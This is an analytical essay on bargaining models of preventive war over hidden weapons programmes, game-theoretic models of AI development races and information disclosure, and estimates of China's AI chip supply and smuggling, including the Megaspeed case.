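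Saddam also misjudged American resolve. For a decade he had broken the terms that ended the Gulf War, and the United States had answered with occasional air strikes. He hoped that French or Russian opposition would prevent an invasion and, if it didn't, that enough American casualties would turn American opinion against the war.

### A model of hidden investment

War is now widely understood as a failure of bargaining (Lake and Wan 2025, *Paradigm Shift*). Besides private information, Fearon identified another reason bargaining can fail. A state that is growing stronger can't bind itself not to exploit its strength later, so a declining rival may attack while it still has the advantage. Earlier models of this problem took the shift in power as given, as when one economy outgrows another. Debs and Monteiro pointed out that most large, rapid shifts come from military investment, which a state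 can choose not to make.

The basic game has two rounds. In the first, a target decides whether to invest in a new capability at cost *k*. If it invests, its rival sees proof with probability *p*. If the rival sees no proof, it cannot tell whether the target has invested. The rival then either attacks or offers a division of whatever the two states are disputing. The new capability is not ready until the second round, so the rival has time to destroy it. If the rival doesn't attack, a target that has invested will get a better offer in the second round.

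Two other quantities matter. The effect of militarisation, *E*, is how much the new capability would add to the target's share, discounted slightly because the gain comes later. The cost of a preventive attack, *C*, is the part of the prize that fighting would waste.

If *E* is no greater than *k*, the target has no reason to invest. If *E* is greater than *k* but no greater than *C*, the target invests and the rival tolerates it, because even a successful attack would do the rival more harm than good. In *What Caused the Iraq War?*, a debate on a political science blog, Debs and Monteiro (2013) use the second case to explain why the United States did not attack North Korea. North Korea had a nuclear weapons programme, but it could have inflicted terrible damage on South Korea with conventional weapons. The Americans also had few good military options against it even before it had a bomb,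 so they had less to lose when it got one.

In this model, war is possible when *E* exceeds both *k* and *C*, but only if the target can hide its investment. If the rival were certain to see the investment, it would attack, so a target that knew this would not invest, and there would be no war however large the potential shift in power.

Detection does not have to be perfect. Investing in secret brings the target a gain of *E* only if the rival misses it, which happens with probability 1 − *p*. The target therefore has no reason to invest, and peace holds, when

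(1 − *p*) × *E* ≤ *k*.

If *E* is 0.4 of the prize and *k* is 0.1, the rival must have at least a 75 per cent chance of detecting the investment. If *k* falls to 0.05, the minimum rises to 87.5 per cent, because a target that risks less money will accept a lower chance of escaping notice. The same requirement applies to recent proposals to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage.

### What a lack of proof is worth

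When detection is weaker than this, the rival has to decide what to do when it sees no proof. How far a lack of proof should reassure it depends on how good its detection is, as with the search for Soviet missile bases. If it thinks a target is 30 per cent likely to be investing, and it has a 60 per cent chance of detecting an investment, finding no proof should lower its estimate to about 15 per cent.

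Attacking is worthwhile for the rival when the probability that the target is investing, multiplied by *E*, exceeds *C*. When *E* is 0.4 and *C* is 0.06, the rival should attack if that probability is above 15 per cent.

As in Meirowitz and Sartori's model, the target cannot then settle on either choice, because it would gain by doing the opposite of what the rival expected. In the equilibrium that Debs and Monteiro derive, the target invests with probability

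*q* = 1 / [*p* + (1 − *p*) × *E* / *C*].

The rival always attacks if it sees proof. If it sees none, it makes a peaceful offer with probability

*r* = *k* / [(1 − *p*) × *E*]

and attacks otherwise. With *p* at 0.6 and *k* at 0.1, the target invests about 31 per cent of the time, so a lack of proof leaves the rival at exactly 15 per cent, unsure whether an attack is worthwhile. The rival attacks without proof 37.5 per cent of the time, just often enough that the target gains nothing on average by investing.

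The table gives the results for different chances of detection, with *E* at 0.4, *k* at 0.1 and *C* at 0.06 throughout.

| Chance of detecting investment | Target invests | Rival attacks if it sees no proof | Overall chance of war | Share of wars against a target that is not investing |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 15% | 75% | 75% | 85% |
| 40% | 23% | 58% | 62% | 73% |
| 60% | 31% | 38% | 49% | 53% |
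| 70% | 37% | 17% | 38% | 27% |
| 75% or more | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |

With a 60 per cent chance of detection, more than half of the wars are fought against a target that is not investing. Debs and Monteiro call these wars mistaken, though not accidental, because the rival chooses to fight knowing it may be wrong.

Better detection makes both war and mistaken war less likely. Until detection reaches the 75 per cent threshold, improving it also leads the target to invest more often, because a rival that trusts its detectors is less inclined to attack without proof. A government that improved its intelligence from poor to fairly good might therefore find more secret programmes partly because more existed.

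Debs and Monteiro write in their blog posts that war becomes more likely as the cost of a preventive attack falls relative to the threat. That is true when the lower cost makes a state willing to attack at all. Once it is willing, their formula for the two-round game gives the opposite result. With a 60 per cent chance of detection, reducing the cost of war, *C*, from 0.2 to 0.06 lowers the chance of war from 64 to 49 per cent, because the target becomes more careful. But the share of wars that are mistaken rises from 17 to 53 per cent, because a state strong enough to expect a low-cost war will attack on weaker suspicion.

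Debs and Monteiro think the United States was in this position after the attacks of 11 September 2001. American leaders expected to beat Iraq easily, as they had in 1991, so *C* looked small. The attacks made them doubt that their intelligence agencies would detect a programme in time, which lowered *p*. They also feared that Iraq might give a bomb to terrorists, which raised *E*. Cheney reportedly held that the government should treat even a one per cent chance of such a disaster as a certainty. In the model, this makes sense only if the disaster would be at least a hundred times as bad as the war to prevent it.

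The target might instead agree not to invest in return for concessions. Debs and Monteiro examined this in a longer version of the game, where an attack destroys the programme but the target can start again after a number of rounds. A steady concession can keep the target from investing, but it also gives the rival a new reason to attack, because the rival can then stop making the concession until the target is able to rebuild. Sometimes no concession is both large enough to satisfy the target and small enough for the rival to prefer it to war, even when both sides are very patient.

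### Lake's objections

Debs and Monteiro developed their account partly in answer to Lake's *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010). Lake accepted that bargaining theory captured much of the conflict but thought it could not explain the war. He attributed the failures of information less to secrets than to bias and self-deception in both capitals. Washington believed that Saddam was uniquely evil and paid little attention to contrary evidence, while Saddam made little effort to find out how determined Washington was. Lake concluded that the study of war needed a new theory based on how people actually think.

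In his reply to Debs and Monteiro, he questioned whether there had been any uncertainty for their model to explain. Everyone in the administration, he wrote, was "absolutely convinced" that Iraq was developing banned weapons. If so, the administration acted on a confident but false belief rather than taking a calculated risk.

Debs and Monteiro answered that American officials could not rule out that Iraq was building weapons, though they were not certain of it, and doubted that they would catch a later attempt in time. Debs and Monteiro agreed that the administration had demanded exceptionally strong proof that Iraq was unarmed. But they thought its particular biases were not necessary to produce the war, because many people outside the administration supported it too. They also insisted that Iraq's inability to commit to not arming could lead to war only if the United States could not see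 what Iraq was doing.

The inspections of early 2003 offer a test of these positions. Suppose an official in October 2002 thought it 80 per cent likely that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, and gave the inspectors an 80 per cent chance of finding such a programme if it existed. When they found nothing, he should have lowered his estimate to about 44 per cent. Cheney did not lower his, and said on 16 March 2003 that ElBaradei was wrong. That supports Lake, since the observer in the model always learns from an unsuccessful search. But 44 per cent is well above the 15 per cent at which an attack becomes worthwhile in the example, so an official who learned properly might still have favoured war.

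Whether he should have done so depends heavily on the cost of the war, which the administration badly underestimated. If *C* was really 0.3 and not 0.06, an attack would have needed a probability of at least 75 per cent to be worthwhile. Lake objected that the administration had thought about removing Saddam but not about governing Iraq afterwards. He suspected that it had avoided a realistic estimate of the cost because one would have weakened public support. An article in Washington Monthly made the related objection that occupying Iraq and making it a democracy had been part of the plan from the start, and that the theory did not clearly explain why. Debs and Monteiro can explain why a government would fight on a suspicion, but they take its estimate of the cost as given, and in Iraq that estimate was as damaging as the mistake about weapons.

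William Spaniel, then a doctoral student in political science, raised a different objection. By mid-February 2003 the United States had about 100,000 troops in Kuwait, a costly signal that Saddam could hardly mistake for a bluff. Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, later recalled that Iraqi officials became "almost frantic" in handing over material and finding people to interview. Spaniel argued that if uncertainty had been the problem, this was the time for the United States to negotiate, but it continued towards war. Debs and Monteiro replied that Blix had written this in a memoir, and that his reports before the war had been ambiguous. They added that even if the United States had known for certain that Iraq had no programme in March 2003, this would not have shown that it could detect a later one.

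That last argument makes it very hard for any inspection to prevent a war, since no search can show what a country will do in five years. It also gives too little weight to the inspectors' presence. Spaniel pointed out that inspectors not only look for evidence but also close off the cheapest places to build a weapon, so a state that still wants one has to pay more. This raises *k* in the condition for peace. If inspections doubled *k* from 0.05 to 0.1, the necessary chance of detection would fall from 87.5 to 75 per cent. Restarting a nuclear programme would have been harder in an Iraq full of inspectors than in the Iraq of 1998 to 2002, and the United States could have tried to keep the inspectors there.

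### How close the programme seems

In the two-round game, an investment either succeeds by the next round or fails because the rival attacks. Real nuclear programmes take years, and a rival can wait to see how they progress. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a rival that watches a programme and attacks only if a weapon seems imminent and the two sides have not made a deal. Bas and Coe found that the progress of real programmes, and intelligence estimates of that progress, explained the outcomes of most confrontations between a state seeking nuclear weapons and a possible attacker. A government is therefore more likely to attack because it thinks a bomb is close than because it has discovered a programme.

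In the central version of the model, a programme has an early stage and an advanced one, and the observer occasionally learns which stage it has reached. Bas and Coe show that a long period without news makes the observer more worried. Suppose that each year an early programme has a 20 per cent chance of becoming advanced, and an advanced one has a 10 per cent chance of producing a bomb, which everyone would notice. An observer who last knew the programme was at the early stage should put the chance that it is now advanced at 18 per cent after one year without news, 59 per cent after five years and 80 per cent after ten.

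In Debs and Monteiro's game, by contrast, a lack of proof is reassuring. The difference comes from what the observer already believes. In their game, the observer does not know whether its rival is investing at all, and it would have been more likely to see proof if the rival were. Bas and Coe's observer assumes that the programme is continuing and does not know how far it has got. News is equally likely at either stage, so the observer learns nothing about the stage from a lack of news, while the programme has had more time to advance.

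American officials made both kinds of judgement about Iraq after the inspectors left in 1998. Iraq had stopped its nuclear programme, so four years without inspections had not brought it closer to a bomb. The gap would have been alarming if Iraq had kept the programme going, as it had in the 1980s. An analyst who estimated how far Iraq might have got since 1998 was assuming that the programme was still running, and that assumption most needed checking.

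The timing of the invasion fits Bas and Coe's account poorly, because the agencies did not think an Iraqi bomb was imminent. They thought Iraq would probably have one by the end of the decade, or sooner if it could buy the fissile material abroad. Fear that it would do so may have hastened the decision to invade. The administration may also have believed that a war would be easier in 2003 than later, whatever stage the programme had reached.

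Bas and Coe also found that better monitoring, or sabotage that delays a programme, can encourage a state to seek nuclear weapons. One likely reason is that an observer who expects good warning can wait, so starting a programme is less dangerous. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* concludes from this that each policy should be judged by its effect on every country that might want a bomb, because a measure that stops one may encourage another.

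In later work, Bas and Coe argued that a deal to stop a nuclear programme is most likely either when the programme is rudimentary or when the other side believes the programme is close to success. A late deal must be more generous, although the threat behind it is immediate war rather than sanctions. A state that expects a generous late offer will therefore turn down an early one and keep building.

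## 2013 to 2023: does knowing a rival's capability make a technology race safer?

In Debs and Monteiro's model, hidden investment is dangerous because a suspicious rival may attack. A race to build a powerful technology can also end badly without an attack, because developers who fear losing may skip tests and precautions, and an accident could harm everyone. Between 2013 and 2023, a few researchers used game theory to ask whether such an accident becomes more or less likely when competitors know how capable their rivals are.

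Knowing a rival's capability could plausibly make a race safer or more dangerous. A developer who overestimates a rival may take needless risks, as fear of a German atomic bomb tempted the Americans to do. But learning that a rival really is close behind gives a developer good reason to hurry.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *x*, that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. It chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its performance is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest performance wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

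A team receives 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team receives 1 minus its enmity, a number between 0 and 1. A team with enmity 0 does not care who wins, and a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, determines how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is small, a careless team can beat a much more capable one.

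Armstrong and colleagues compared three conditions: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's. They thought the first condition was close to the truth about AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had, but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 1 and μ is 2. If the teams know nothing, both choose complete safety, because a small cut would raise a team's chance of winning too little to justify the risk. If each knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half that capability. A strong team takes more precautions because it expects to win anyway, while a weak one accepts more risk to improve its chance of winning.

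If both capabilities are public, the winner's safety equals its lead. If the leader is ahead by 0.1 and chooses a safety of 0.5, the other team can win by setting its own safety just below 0.4, and it would rather have a 40 per cent chance of success than lose for certain. The leader therefore has to reduce its safety to 0.1, where the other team can no longer undercut it.

The table applies these rules to two pairs of teams and gives the average for all possible pairs.

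| Capabilities of the two teams | Chance of disaster if each knows only its own | Chance of disaster if each knows both |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1.6 and 1.5 | 20% | 90% |
| 1.0 and 0.1 | 50% | 10% |
| Average for all pairs | 33% | 42% |

Public knowledge of capabilities makes a race much safer when the teams are unequal, but much more dangerous when they are close. On average it does more harm than good here, because close races are fairly common. When teams know only their own capability, a reckless winner has to be a weak team, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which becomes rare as μ grows. Armstrong and colleagues called this result an information hazard, a case where true information does harm.

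They also found exceptions. If enmity and μ are both 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent when two teams know nothing, 78 per cent when each knows only its own capability and 67 per cent when both capabilities are public. Ignorance is still safest, but public knowledge is now safer than private knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to share information in such races and to keep it secret when enmity or μ is higher. They acknowledged that secrecy could make it harder for teams to trust one another and reach agreements.

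All these results assume that the best performer always wins, however small its advantage. A team that is 0.01 behind has no chance unless it cuts safety. Real research also depends on luck, so a slightly weaker laboratory may find the answer first.

### A race that the weaker side can win

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states. Capability, safety and enmity work as before, and each state's performance is *k* = *x* − *s*. State 1 now wins with probability

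exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)],

where exp is the exponential function and *m* is decisiveness, which measures how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. When *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss. A performance gap of 0.5 gives the leader a 62 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 95 per cent when it is 6 and 99 per cent when it is 10. As *m* rises without limit, the race becomes the one that Armstrong and colleagues described.

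Decisiveness changes how much a state gains by cutting corners. Suppose two equally capable states with an enmity of 1 both choose complete safety. Each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. Now suppose one of them lowers its safety to 0.8. When *m* is 1, its chance of winning rises to 55 per cent but its expected payoff falls to 0.44, so the cut is not worthwhile. When *m* is 10, its chance rises to 88 per cent and its payoff to 0.70. Its rival then has to respond, and both continue cutting. If they know that they are equally capable, the formula implies that they will stop at a safety of 2/*m*. They therefore keep complete safety when *m* is 2, but fall to 0.2 when *m* is 10, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

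Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as an example of a race that became more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well how long it would take to build a bomb, and their spending rose steeply. In 1945 they tested a bomb, although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

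The example fits the model only loosely. Publishing results about fission is not a safety precaution, and the physicists did check Teller's idea and found it very unlikely. The United States also entered the war in December 1941, so greater hostility could explain the hurry just as well as greater decisiveness.

### When disclosure helps

Disclosure has the same two opposite effects in this model. States compete less if they learn they are far apart in capability, but cut safety to win if they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the race is safer when both states know each other's capability than when each knows only its own, except when decisiveness is high. With enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, private knowledge becomes safer once decisiveness, *m*, exceeds 6.

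When luck matters more, both sides in a close race take more precautions, and the effect is stronger if they know that the race is close. In a decisive race, where luck matters little, each side can greatly improve its chances with a small cut in safety. As *m* falls and luck matters more, the same cut achieves much less, so both sides quickly restore their precautions. A state that knows only its own capability cannot tell whether the race is close, so it becomes more careful only slowly. Weak states continue to gamble, and they win more often because luck plays a larger part.

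Secrecy is not always safer, even in a very decisive race. In the exception that Armstrong and colleagues found, the race is perfectly decisive, enmity and μ are both 0.5, and public knowledge is still better. With the values 0.9 and 1.44, their formulas give a 49 per cent chance of disaster whether knowledge is public or private, so the advantage that secrecy gains above an *m* of 6 disappears again as the race becomes perfectly decisive.

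Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that disclosure is more useful early in a field's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and more dangerous near the end of a race. This conclusion is hard to apply because nobody has measured *m* for a real technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging it from how fast and how confidently the participants expect to make progress, but those expectations can be wrong.

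In another version of the model, the loser's carelessness matters too, because both states run dangerous tests during the race. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own precautions and takes fewer of them. As the loser contributes more of the risk, disaster becomes more likely, whether states know both sides' capabilities, neither side's or only their own.

Their historical cases give the theory limited support. They argue that the United States built missiles quickly in the late 1950s because it wrongly believed it was behind, and that the Soviet Union might have prevented this by proving how few missiles it had. But the Kennedy administration approved much of the build-up after it knew the missile gap did not exist. Their example of a public demonstration that started a close race is Sputnik, which did make the United States speed up its satellite programme, though they concede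 that the space race was probably less dangerous than many others. Their example of secrecy avoiding a race is South Africa, which built a few nuclear weapons without provoking its rivals to do the same. But South Africa was not racing a near-equal to be first, so the case is weak evidence about two close competitors.

### How far behind the laggard is

In these models, each state makes one choice and the race ends. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models a race with many rounds. The two sides gain knowledge at random, so the one behind may catch up. In each round, a side can wait to understand the technology better or use it at once. If it uses the technology, it chooses between a powerful version that is more likely to cause a disaster and a weaker version that it understands better.

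Whether narrowing the gap makes a disaster more likely depends on how hostile the competitors are and how capable the laggard is. If they are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard uses a risky version of the technology only if it catches up, so catching up raises the risk. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it will use a risky version while it is still behind, and the risk falls once it has caught up. Stafford and colleagues compare the laggard to a runner near the end of a race. A runner who is far behind gives up, and one who is level can hope to win honestly, but one who is a little behind may see cheating as the only chance.

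This makes it harder to predict what a misjudgement will do. Suppose two very hostile states are level, but one thinks it is slightly behind. It may take a risk it would otherwise have avoided. If it thinks it is hopelessly behind, it may give up, and the same kind of error will have made the race safer. People who disagree about how far Chinese AI models are behind American ones may therefore also disagree about whether a smaller gap would be dangerous.

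*Safety Not Guaranteed* also warns that if competitors are holding back from the most dangerous version of a technology, making that version safer may persuade them to use it. The total risk may then fall less than expected or even rise. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements do reduce the risk.

The leader might instead give the laggard a reason to hold back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines a pact in which the leader shares some of its technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Such a pact can sometimes last without anyone to enforce it. But when the rewards of winning are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between the two sides falls within certain ranges, so negotiators who misjudge the gap may propose a pact that cannot work.

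### Being wrong about a rival

The models compare states that know a rival's capability with states that know they are unsure of it, and leave out states that are confidently wrong. In the private condition, each state knows the correct range of values for its rival's capability and how likely each value is, so its expectations are right on average. The American analysts who forecast 500 Soviet missiles had the wrong range. The habits that Jervis described, such as planning for the worst case, can also push many observers in the same direction, so their errors do not cancel out.

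This omits the effect of a false alarm, which a small change to the 2013 model can show. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.5 and its rival 0.9, with enmity at 1. If the leader knows the rival's capability, it chooses a safety of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. If a false alarm convinces it that the rival has 1.4, it cuts its safety to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90 per cent. The leader gains nothing from the extra risk, because the rival is too weak to win whatever it does.

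The effect is different when the leader misses a rival's programme. Suppose the rival has a capability of 1.4, but the leader thinks it has 0.9 and again chooses a safety of 0.6. The rival can win by setting its safety just below 0.5, which makes the chance of disaster about 50 per cent. If the leader had known the truth, the chance would have been 90 per cent. The leader's mistake loses it the race but makes a disaster less likely, so the error that harms one state most is not always the most dangerous for everyone.

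The rival in this example also gains by looking weak, so it has no reason to correct the leader. In the public condition, states see each other's true capabilities, so none of them chooses what to reveal or bluffs as Khrushchev did. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that later models let states disclose information voluntarily or spy on each other.

Even an honest demonstration may not reveal a rival's capability, because outsiders see performance, which in the models is capability minus safety. A rival that produces an impressive system ahead of schedule may be very capable, or it may have skipped safety tests.

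The models are also symmetrical. Both states draw their capability from the same range, feel the same enmity and have the same kind of information. In practice one state may publish its research while another hides it, or one may have much better spies, as Japan did before its war with Russia in 1904. The results do not show whether it is safer for only one side to disclose.

States may misjudge the race itself as well as each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that both states know the value of *m*, and warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could make a race more dangerous. If two equally capable states know each other's capability exactly but believe that *m* is 10 when it is really 2, they will choose a safety of 0.2 and accept an 80 per cent chance of disaster, even though complete safety would have served them better.

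Finally, each model has a single prize. AI developers release one system after another, learn from their rivals' products and can lose a lead within months. A developer that expects another chance next year has less reason to take risks now. But it will also be tempted to cut corners many times, and several developers may end up using dangerous systems. The many rounds in Stafford and colleagues' model capture some of this, but their players still compete to be first to a decisive advantage.

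### What players did in simulated races

Role-playing games let people misunderstand, deceive and surprise one another in ways that equations leave out. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 sessions of the game *Intelligence Rising* between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually formed four teams, representing the United States, China and two technology companies. In each turn the teams chose policies and divided their research effort among possible AI projects, and they could keep either decision secret.

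Secrecy and deception were common. Teams spied on each other and stole research, and some signed agreements to slow down and then carried on in private. Governments struggled to keep up with what the companies had built. The technology companies almost always began to race even when all research was public. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing, sometimes after learning from published research or espionage how close the leader was. Near the end of almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy the most advanced AI whether it wanted to delay for safety reasons, and no team did.

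This is weak evidence about real governments and companies. The findings come from the recollections of three facilitators, who also designed the game and helped write the paper. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Most of the players, including those who played China, were from Europe or North America, and many already worked on AI risk or were training to do so. No lives were at stake when a player took a chance on an unsafe system in the last turn.

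The designers had also built some of the results into the rules. Companies would outpace governments unless the governments acted early, so it is unsurprising that governments were usually short of information. Teams had victory conditions and a limited number of turns, which may have encouraged them to gamble at the end. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They do not report how often companies raced when research was secret, so their observation about public research cannot show whether openness made racing more likely.

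## Since 2022: estimating AI computing power that a rival does not report

Analysts can't measure a real competitor's AI capability with a single number, as game theorists can in their models, so they usually start with compute, the computing power that developers need to train and run AI models. Compute comes from chips, and making, shipping, housing and powering them leaves traces. In October 2022 the United States banned exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, which gave analysts a strong reason to count China's chips but also gave many of the people who knew the numbers a reason to misstate them.

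### Reasons to hide and reasons to exaggerate

Before the ban, Chinese companies could openly buy the best AI chips from Nvidia, the American company that leads the market. After the ban, Nvidia designed slower chips for China that the rules still allowed. The United States tightened the rules in October 2023, so Nvidia designed a weaker chip called the H20. In April 2025 the United States began requiring a licence to export the H20 as well. It lifted that restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports. Each time the United States narrowed the legal supply, smuggling became more profitable and buyers had more reason not to disclose what they owned.

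Chinese supercomputing centres had also become more secretive. According to Tom's Hardware's *China May Have Unmatched Supercomputer Abilities, Third Exascale Machine Apparently Online*, China kept its fastest machines off the TOP500, a public ranking of supercomputers, for fear of attracting more sanctions. Dealers in smuggled chips were less secretive, because selling the chips is legal inside China. They hid from American officials but had to let customers find them, so reporters could find them too.

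Other people gained by making China's supply look plentiful. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reported that an executive of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, claimed Chinese firms had largely overcome the American controls. Such a claim helps Huawei win customers and suggests to Washington that the controls are futile. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the controls have been "incredibly successful", and that Chinese officials who call them futile are probably trying to influence American policy. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, so it gains from strict controls. The paper cites Chinese executives who say they are short of chips, but they may also gain from saying so if it persuades someone to sell them more.

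Nvidia loses sales when officials suspect its customers of smuggling. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said there was "no evidence" of diversion, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility*.

### From chips to advantage

An analyst who wants to know what a rival can do with its chips has to make six estimates, each depending on the one before.

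| Estimate | What outsiders can observe | What they usually cannot observe | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made, bought, smuggled or rented | Company accounts, customs records, prosecutions | Undetected smuggling, the customers of cloud companies | Too low if analysts count only known cases |
| Chips installed and working | Satellite images, cooling equipment, power supply, local notices | Types of chip, breakdowns, empty racks | Too high from deliveries, too low from confirmed sites |
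| Chips given to one training run | Technical papers, company statements | How a company divides its chips | Too high if analysts treat a national total as one machine |
| Operations performed | Details in technical papers | Idle time, failed runs | Too high from peak speeds, too low from the final run alone |
| Capability | Public models and tests | Unreleased models, copying | Either way |
| Military or economic use | Procurement notices, revenue, surveys | How well the systems would work in a war | Too high from demonstrations |

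### Chips that China makes or buys legally

Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100 equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. A chip that can perform half as many operations per second counts as half an H100. The conversion ignores memory and software, which can matter a lot. For example, an H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100 but may be the better chip for running a finished model.

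The most reliable figures are for legal imports, because the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD publish accounts. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated that China had legally bought about 460,000 H100 equivalents, with a range of 395,000 to 570,000. He estimated that Chinese firms had made another 904,000 H100 equivalents, about 700,000 of them by Huawei. The range for all Chinese-made chips is wide, at 560,000 to 1.1 million, partly because outsiders are unsure how well the chips perform.

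Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes data on AI, has estimated Huawei's output from the parts available to the company. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, Somala (2026) estimated that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and would make 1.5 million in 2026. He expected the 2026 chips to equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of the 23 million he expected from Nvidia. Even at the extremes of his ranges, that share reached only 6 per cent.

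Somala's estimate depends on high-bandwidth memory, which the most powerful AI chips need and China can so far make only in small amounts. He calculated how many chips Huawei could build from Chinese memory, smuggled memory, a stockpile of South Korean parts and a slower substitute. American analysts reasoned similarly about uranium in the 1940s, but were wrong because the Soviet Union had found more ore than they knew about. Somala tested his estimate against this kind of error and found that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable memory as China could make in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

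A policy change can quickly make such a count obsolete. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's more powerful H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated smuggling in two ways. It first listed public allegations that chips were diverted from legal routes in 2024 and 2025. The list came to about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s, and two cases made up nearly nine-tenths of it. In one, announced in March 2026, US prosecutors accused a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro of masterminding a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. He has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not charged Supermicro itself, according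 to Fortune (2026). The other case was Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.

Epoch AI then had to guess how much smuggling had gone unnoticed. It guessed that between 10 and 80 per cent had been detected, with a middle value of 25 per cent. Detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud influenced this guess, which affects the estimated total more than any single case does. If investigators know of 100,000 smuggled chips, the true total is 125,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and a million at 10 per cent.

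The other method starts from the black market inside China. Journalists had found dozens of dealers, so Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell. For 2024, it assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The low figures give a total of fewer than 8,000 chips, and the high figures give 1.8 million.

The two methods gave middle estimates of 530,000 and 700,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI combined them into an estimate of 660,000 by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Zakaria's figure was 452,000. For 2024 alone, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research centre, had estimated 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. These three estimates are not fully independent, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method.

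Estimates have tended to rise as cases have come to light. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* estimated "tens of thousands" of smuggled chips in 2024, whereas the institute's later estimate for that year was 169,000. Zakaria raised his figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100 equivalents after the Supermicro charges. A good estimate already allows for undiscovered smuggling, so a new case should raise the total if it is larger than the estimate had allowed for, as Zakaria thought the Supermicro case was. A case of the expected size only moves some chips from the undiscovered part of the total to the discovered part.

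Customs records offer a partial check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling could explain the difference, but so could differences in how countries record goods in transit. Shipments into Malaysia are harder to interpret because, as Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* points out, they could be supplying Malaysia's own new data centres or passing through to China.

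Procurement notices can be used to identify buyers, but they are little help in estimating the total number of chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. This is good evidence that such institutions can get the chips, but 56 is tiny compared with estimates in the hundreds of thousands.

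### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed began in 2023 as the offshore unit of a Chinese gaming company and soon became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. According to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had spent about $2 billion on Nvidia chips and had allegedly made them available to Chinese companies or sent them on to China.

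That December, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so might have gone to China, but they might also have been in a warehouse or running somewhere Nvidia had not looked. Epoch AI's model therefore allows for the possibility that none of them reached China. Nvidia said its review had found no diversion, and Megaspeed denied any wrongdoing, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*.

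In November 2026 the US Commerce and Justice departments described their investigation in a joint statement. According to an AFP report relayed in Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024*, they said Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025. The New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary still kept receiving large shipments for eight months. Nvidia replied that it had the Commerce Department's permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

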